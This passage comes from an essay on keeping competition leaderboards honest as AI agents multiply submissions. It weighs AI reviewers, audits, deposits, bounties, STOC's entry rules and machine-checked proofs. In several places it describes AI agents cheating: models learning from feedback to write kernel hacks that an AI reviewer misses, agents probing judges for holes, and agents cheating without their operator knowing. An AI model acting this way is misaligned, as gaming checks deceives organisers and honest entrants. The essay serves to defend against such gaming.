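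Detailed feedback makes it easier for a model to learn how to get past an AI reviewer. When the software used by Tehrani and colleagues detects a hack, it sends the submitting model an explanation and advice on how to avoid the problem. The model may then write a legitimate kernel, or it may learn to write hacks that the reviewer doesn't recognise. An organiser could reduce this risk by using a second, private reviewer for the final decision. It could also run the public reviewer on its own server to limit attempts and save every version. If an entry passed only on its tenth attempt, a person could compare it with the nine failed versions.

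## Which practices still work as submissions multiply?

AI reviewers make mistakes, so people still have to confirm what they flag, and organisers can't recruit people as fast as agents produce submissions. Baslak and colleagues counted 182,798 submissions to GPU MODE's three contests for AMD chips in 32 days, or about 5,700 a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would take 476 hours a day, so 60 people would have to work eight hours every day without a day off. The organisers would need about 670 volunteers if each gave five hours a week, which is roughly what members of the WCA's Integrity Committee give.

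Parameter Golf drew an average of about 36 submissions a day over its eight weeks, by OpenAI's figures. At five minutes each, one person could read a day's submissions in three hours. But five minutes is probably too short for a program that hides what it does, and there were hundreds of submissions on the busiest days. Reading 300 at half an hour each would take 150 hours.

### Checking only would-be records

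Most submissions never come near the top of the ranking, so reviewers could check only those that claim a record. The amount of work this saves depends on the order in which good entries arrive.

Suppose n entries arrive in random order of quality and no two have the same score. The last is as likely as any other to be the best, so it sets a record with probability 1/n. The same reasoning applied to each earlier entry when it arrived, so the expected number of records is:

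1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) explains that this holds whatever the distribution of scores. It gives about 8 records among 2,000 entries and 13 among 182,798 (or about 35 if those entries are split evenly between three leaderboards). With so few records, a reviewer could spend a whole day on each.

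Parameter Golf had 47 accepted records among its 2,000 or so submissions, nearly six times the number expected if entries had arrived in random order. Many entries were small changes to the current top scorers, so later ones tended to be better.

Franke and colleagues study a model in which each entry is better than the one before by an average amount c, plus random variation. For one kind of variation, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that entry n sets a record has an exact formula:

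(1 − e^(−c)) ÷ (1 − e^(−cn))

As n grows, this chance settles at 1 − e^(−c), so the number of records grows in proportion to the number of entries. If c is 0.02, which is about 1.6% of the standard deviation, the model gives 44 records among 2,000 entries. Among 182,798 entries it gives about 3,600, compared with 13 without the steady gain. At half an hour each, checking those 3,600 records would take about 57 hours a day over the 32 days. I chose c to bring the result close to Parameter Golf's figure, so the match isn't evidence for the model.

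Copying makes the problem worse. Franke and colleagues found that a steady gain produces more extra records when scores are closely bunched, as they will be when entries copy the same leader. Requiring each record to beat the last by a minimum margin limits the number of records. If scores can improve by at most 0.20 and the margin is 0.01, there can be only 20 records. This limit is also why the Ladder mechanism reveals so little about the test data.

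False claims aren't limited in this way, because removing a false record restores the old threshold, and the next cheat can claim to have beaten it. Baslak and colleagues counted 5,041 hacked submissions in the AMD contests. If each had claimed a record, reviewers would have had that many more entries to check.

A false record can also keep honest ones from being recognised. While Twinkle's stored answers held first place at 1.2 ms, second place was 7.1 ms. An honest program that took 5 ms would have beaten second place but would not have counted as a record. Organisers should therefore compare new entries with the best verified score, not the top score on the public list.

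A careful cheat could also aim for second place. To cover the top ten, reviewers would have to check every entry that ranks there when it is submitted. If entries arrive in random order, that means checking about 62 of 2,000 entries, or 108 of 182,798, which is still manageable. But steady gains and false claims raise these numbers too.

### When do random audits deter cheating?

Organisers can also inspect a random share of all entries and hope that the risk discourages cheats. Suppose a false entry is worth G to the entrant if it survives and costs them L if the organiser catches it. The organiser audits a share q of entries, and an audit exposes a false entry with probability d. On average, the cheat earns:

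(1 − qd) × G − qd × L

Cheating stops paying when this is negative, which happens when:

qd > G ÷ (G + L)

The table applies this to 5,700 entries a day, assuming that each audit takes five minutes and that audits catch 80% of the false entries they examine.

| Loss if caught | Chance of being caught must exceed | Share of entries to audit | Reviewer-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | Impossible | – |
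| Equal to the gain | 50% | 62.5% | 298 |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 12.5% | 60 |
| 99 times the gain | 1% | 1.25% | 6 |

Most online contests are close to the first row because accounts are free. Someone who loses an account can open another in a minute, so L is almost zero and no realistic audit rate will deter them. But if accounts are hard to replace, agents that submit in bulk are easier to catch. With a 1% chance of detection per entry, someone who makes 300 false entries from one account has a 95% chance of losing it.

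A refundable deposit gives every entrant something to lose. Suppose a false entry is worth $1,000, and the organiser audits 10% of entries and detects 80% of the false ones it audits. The chance of being caught is then 8%, and the deposit has to exceed $11,500 for cheating to lose money on average. A company could afford that more easily than a student. Honest entrants would also risk losing the money to a false accusation, so a person should confirm every finding before the organiser keeps a deposit.

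Verified identity makes a ban harder to evade, but checking takes time. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) say the conference's submission site may need a couple of weeks to verify authors without an institution. Their post appeared on 15 October and recommended that these authors create an account by the next day. Even a verified identity deters only people who value their reputation or expect to enter again, so it does little against someone who wants a single prize.

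Delaying the prize helps in two ways. If the organiser pays immediately and can't recover the money, a cheat keeps G even when caught, and the condition becomes qd > G ÷ L. No audit rate can satisfy that if the loss is smaller than the prize. A delay also gives other people time to find the flaw. Suppose they have a 2% chance of finding it each week (an invented figure). A 26-week delay then raises the total chance of detection from 8% to about 46%, and the necessary deposit falls from $11,500 to about $1,200. Honest winners would have to wait six months for their money, though, and a company that wanted publicity from a false record would get it before the prize was due.

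These calculations apply to a cheat who weighs the consequences, but agents may cheat without their operator's knowledge. Even then, a possible loss can give the operator a reason to read the logs before submitting. Audits also don't deter anyone from using an exploit that auditors can't recognise, because d is then close to zero.

Organisers can improve d without hiring anyone. CAISI found that its AI reviewers identified unintended solutions more reliably when they had the intended solution for comparison. Clearer rules also reduced false positives. One CAISI task had forbidden models to look up any additional information about a software vulnerability, although staff thought downloading the program's source code was reasonable. The new rule allows the download but forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability.

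### STOC's limits on entry

An organiser can instead try to receive fewer submissions. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, publishes no ranking, but its committee also has to pick the best papers from a growing number of submissions. It received about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new limits, because AI tools let people write papers on important problems that they don't understand.

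The STOC call for papers limits each person to five submissions as an author. All authors must be human and give their names. They must post the paper publicly before the deadline and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. Anyone who needs an exception can email the committee's chair to request one.

STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, slightly above the forecast and about twice the earlier total. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, had grown by 50% and 66%. STOC's limits didn't keep the workload at its old level, but they may still have reduced submissions. Its deadline came later than the other two, and nobody knows how many papers it would have received without the limits. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, members would average about 50 papers each, unless outside reviewers took some.

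A cap of five papers per person can't do much when growth comes from more people entering, because 1,665 papers could come from 1,665 people with one each. The cap may have kept some papers out, since at least one author on the list has exactly five. It doesn't restrict most newcomers, but it could hurt a student whose supervisor has already used all five places on other papers.

The STOC committee wants authors to stand behind their work, and it says that naming them makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. Reviewers can also put a public paper into an AI tool without breaching confidentiality. But making names and papers public may disadvantage newcomers more than established authors. A reviewer who sees the names may trust a well-known author more than an unknown one, and an author whose paper STOC rejects has already shown the idea to everyone.

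The video takes the most work. In *The STOC Video*, Huiberts (2026) describes spending half a week on a polished video for an earlier conference. STOC 2027 doesn't require polish, but if a plain recording takes one day, 1,665 of them would take about 1,665 working days. Watching them all once would take the committee between 555 and 833 hours. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* therefore don't require reviewers to watch the videos, but reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This puts authors who are nervous on camera or less fluent in English at risk.

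The presenter must be a listed author and appear in the recording, so an agent can't produce the whole submission alone. The video is meant to show that the authors understand the paper, but it doesn't prove that they wrote it, and an author can sincerely explain a mistaken proof. A video would probably not have exposed the flaw in Parameter Golf's n-gram caches, because the entrants who openly described the caches hadn't noticed it.

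Submission caps cause another problem in speed contests, because entrants who don't own the right chip need the organiser's machines to test their code. An organiser could limit ranked submissions but leave test runs unlimited. Newcomers could then still develop their programs, but an agent could also use the test runs to look for holes in the judge.

### Paying rivals to break entries

Codeforces has contestants do some of the checking. Under the preliminary rules it published when it introduced the format, each contestant competes in a room of about 20. The judge first runs each solution on only a few tests, usually two to ten. A contestant whose solution passes can lock it, giving up the right to change it, and then read other people's solutions to the same problem.

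If the contestant finds a mistake, they submit an input that should make the other program fail. The judge runs the program on it. A successful "hack" earns 100 points and the program's author loses the points for that problem, while an unsuccessful hack costs 50 points. With a chance p of success, a hack pays on average when:

100p − 50(1 − p) > 0

So p has to be above one in three. Someone commenting below the rules expected the penalty to prevent floods of random hacks. Preventing them matters more now that an agent could attack every solution in the room within minutes.

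The judge can settle each challenge without a human reviewer because the challenger supplies an input that either breaks the program or doesn't. Assigning contestants to rooms at random also makes it harder to earn points by hacking an accomplice's program. With 10,000 contestants, someone who enters 100 fake accounts will have an average of only 0.19 of them in their own room.

Codeforces uses a different system for its easier rounds. For 12 hours after the contest, anyone can read the solutions and submit inputs to try to break them, but earns no points for doing so, according to a hacking guide by the user qwexd. Codeforces then adds the inputs that broke a solution to its tests and runs every solution again, so one person's discovery can expose the same mistake in thousands of programs.

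Most hacks probably catch honest errors. A commenter under qwexd's guide lists predictable random seeds and inaccurate square roots as the most common targets. But hacking would also catch some cheats, even unfamiliar ones. For example, a slightly altered matrix would have exposed Twinkle's stored answers. Hacking wouldn't catch the merged calls, whose answers were right, or correct code that a contestant copied from a chatbot.

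### Exploit bounties

A bounty pays people who report a flaw in the judge. Its big advantage over review is that the organiser pays once for each flaw instead of once for each submission. Once the flaw is fixed, the improved judge checks every later entry.

The bounty has to compete with what the finder could gain by using the exploit. In the earlier example, a false entry was worth $1,000 and had an 8% chance of detection. If the cheat loses nothing when caught, using the exploit is worth $920 on average, so a purely selfish finder would report it only for more than that. If the cheat would lose an $11,500 deposit when caught, using the exploit is worth nothing on average, and even a small bounty is worth more.

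Organisers who offer bounties should expect agents to send them many worthless reports. They could accept only reports that include a working exploit, then run the exploit on a private copy of the judge. If an empty program gets a high score, for example, they can see the flaw without reading a long argument. Somebody still has to repair the judge without blocking honest entries, which Zhong and colleagues found difficult even when AI agents did both the attacking and the fixing.

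### Answers that carry their own proof

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If someone claims to have factored a large number, the judge can multiply the factors. It doesn't matter who found them, how many attempts they made or whether an AI helped.

Machine-checked proofs extend this to mathematics and software. The entrant writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. A persuasive explanation doesn't affect the result. Unlike a reviewer, the program will reject every invalid proof unless it has a bug, even if the entrant finds a new way to cheat.

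The proof may still establish the wrong thing. Suppose a contest asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers and a proof that its output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The proof is valid, but whoever wrote the formal statement forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

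The amount of human checking depends heavily on who writes that statement. If the organiser writes it before the contest, experts can examine it once and use it for every entry. If entrants write their own, somebody has to read each one, along with the definitions it uses and any assumptions the proof adds. With 5,700 entries a day, the organiser would again have too many to check by hand.

Many records can't be verified from the submission alone. A time depends on a clock, and no mathematical proof can show that a player was holding the controller. Twinkle's stored answers, for example, were all correct, and only the time was false.

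### Giving up the public ranking

Some organisers decide that a ranking isn't worth the trouble. Eric Wastl runs Advent of Code, an annual series of programming puzzles, largely in his free time. After ten years he removed its global leaderboard, and the site for Advent of Code (2026) still doesn't have one.

Wastl's stated reason is that the leaderboard was a major source of stress for him, the site's infrastructure and many users. Some people attacked the site by flooding it with traffic, and others wrongly concluded that they were bad programmers because their times were slower. He doesn't give AI as a reason, though he discourages people from using it to solve the puzzles, comparing this to sending a friend to the gym on your behalf.

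Private leaderboards remain, and the people who run each one decide whether to allow AI. Checking is probably easier on these boards because members often know one another, so someone who cheats risks losing friends or colleagues and can't simply open a new account. But a private board can't show who is fastest in the world, and Wastl asks people not to use these boards to build a new global one.

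On 23 November 2026, the organiser of the Atari Homebrew Awards, known as James, cancelled the ninth edition of these prizes for amateur games, citing AI. James said that AI models could now create full games without a person writing any code (McFerran, 2026, *'I Saw No Path Forward'*).

The Atari Homebrew Awards considered every game released during the year, so a cap on submissions wouldn't have helped. James wanted to reward games coded by people but found no workable rule, according to Rétrologie's *Atari Homebrew Awards suspendus face aux jeux faits par IA* (2026). A complete ban on AI would have excluded talented programmers who used it only for repetitive jobs such as data entry. Without a ban, games made in days would have competed with games that took months. Limiting AI use would have required a way to measure it.

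### Comparing the practices

The table compares the resources each practice requires and what it catches. "D" marks a judgment based on data, sometimes only a single case, and "A" marks one based on argument. A dash means that the practice doesn't apply or that there is no good basis for a judgment.

The table has no separate row for reading only the submissions that would set a record, because this catches the same problems as reading every submission, but only at the top of the ranking. Spending half an hour on each of Parameter Golf's 47 records would take about 42 seconds per submission when averaged over all submissions.

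| Practice | Cost per submission | Splices | Tool assistance | Known exploits | New exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads every entry | 5 to 30 minutes of a reviewer's time | Catches some (D) | Catches some (D) | Catches most (A) | Catches some, often late (D) |
| The organiser replays inputs or reruns code | Seconds to an hour of machine time | Catches most (A) | Misses it (D) | Misses them until someone repairs the judge (D) | Misses them (D) |
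| Physical floor | Almost nothing | Catches only impossible times (D) | Catches only impossible times (A) | Catches only impossible times (D) | Catches only impossible times (D) |
| Fixed rules, as in KernelGuard | Almost nothing | – | – | Catches close copies (D) | Misses them (A) |
| AI reviewer | Some machine time, plus a person for each flag | – | Catches some if the logs are good (D) | Catches many (D) | Catches some (D) |
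| Random audits | A fraction of the cost of full review | Deters if the loss is large (A) | Deters if the loss is large (A) | Deters if the loss is large (A) | Little effect if auditors can't recognise them (A) |
| Caps, public names and a video | Hours or days of the entrant's time | – | May expose authors who don't understand their work (A) | Little effect (A) | Little effect (A) |
| Hacks by rivals | Almost nothing for the organiser | – | Misses it (A) | Catches those that give wrong answers (A) | Catches those that give wrong answers (A) |
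| Exploit bounties | Nothing, but one payment for each flaw | – | – | Blocks them once repaired (A) | Finds some before cheats use them (A) |
| Machine-checked proofs | Some machine time | – | Misses it (A) | Blocks invalid proofs, but not wrong statements (A) | Blocks invalid proofs, but not wrong statements (A) |
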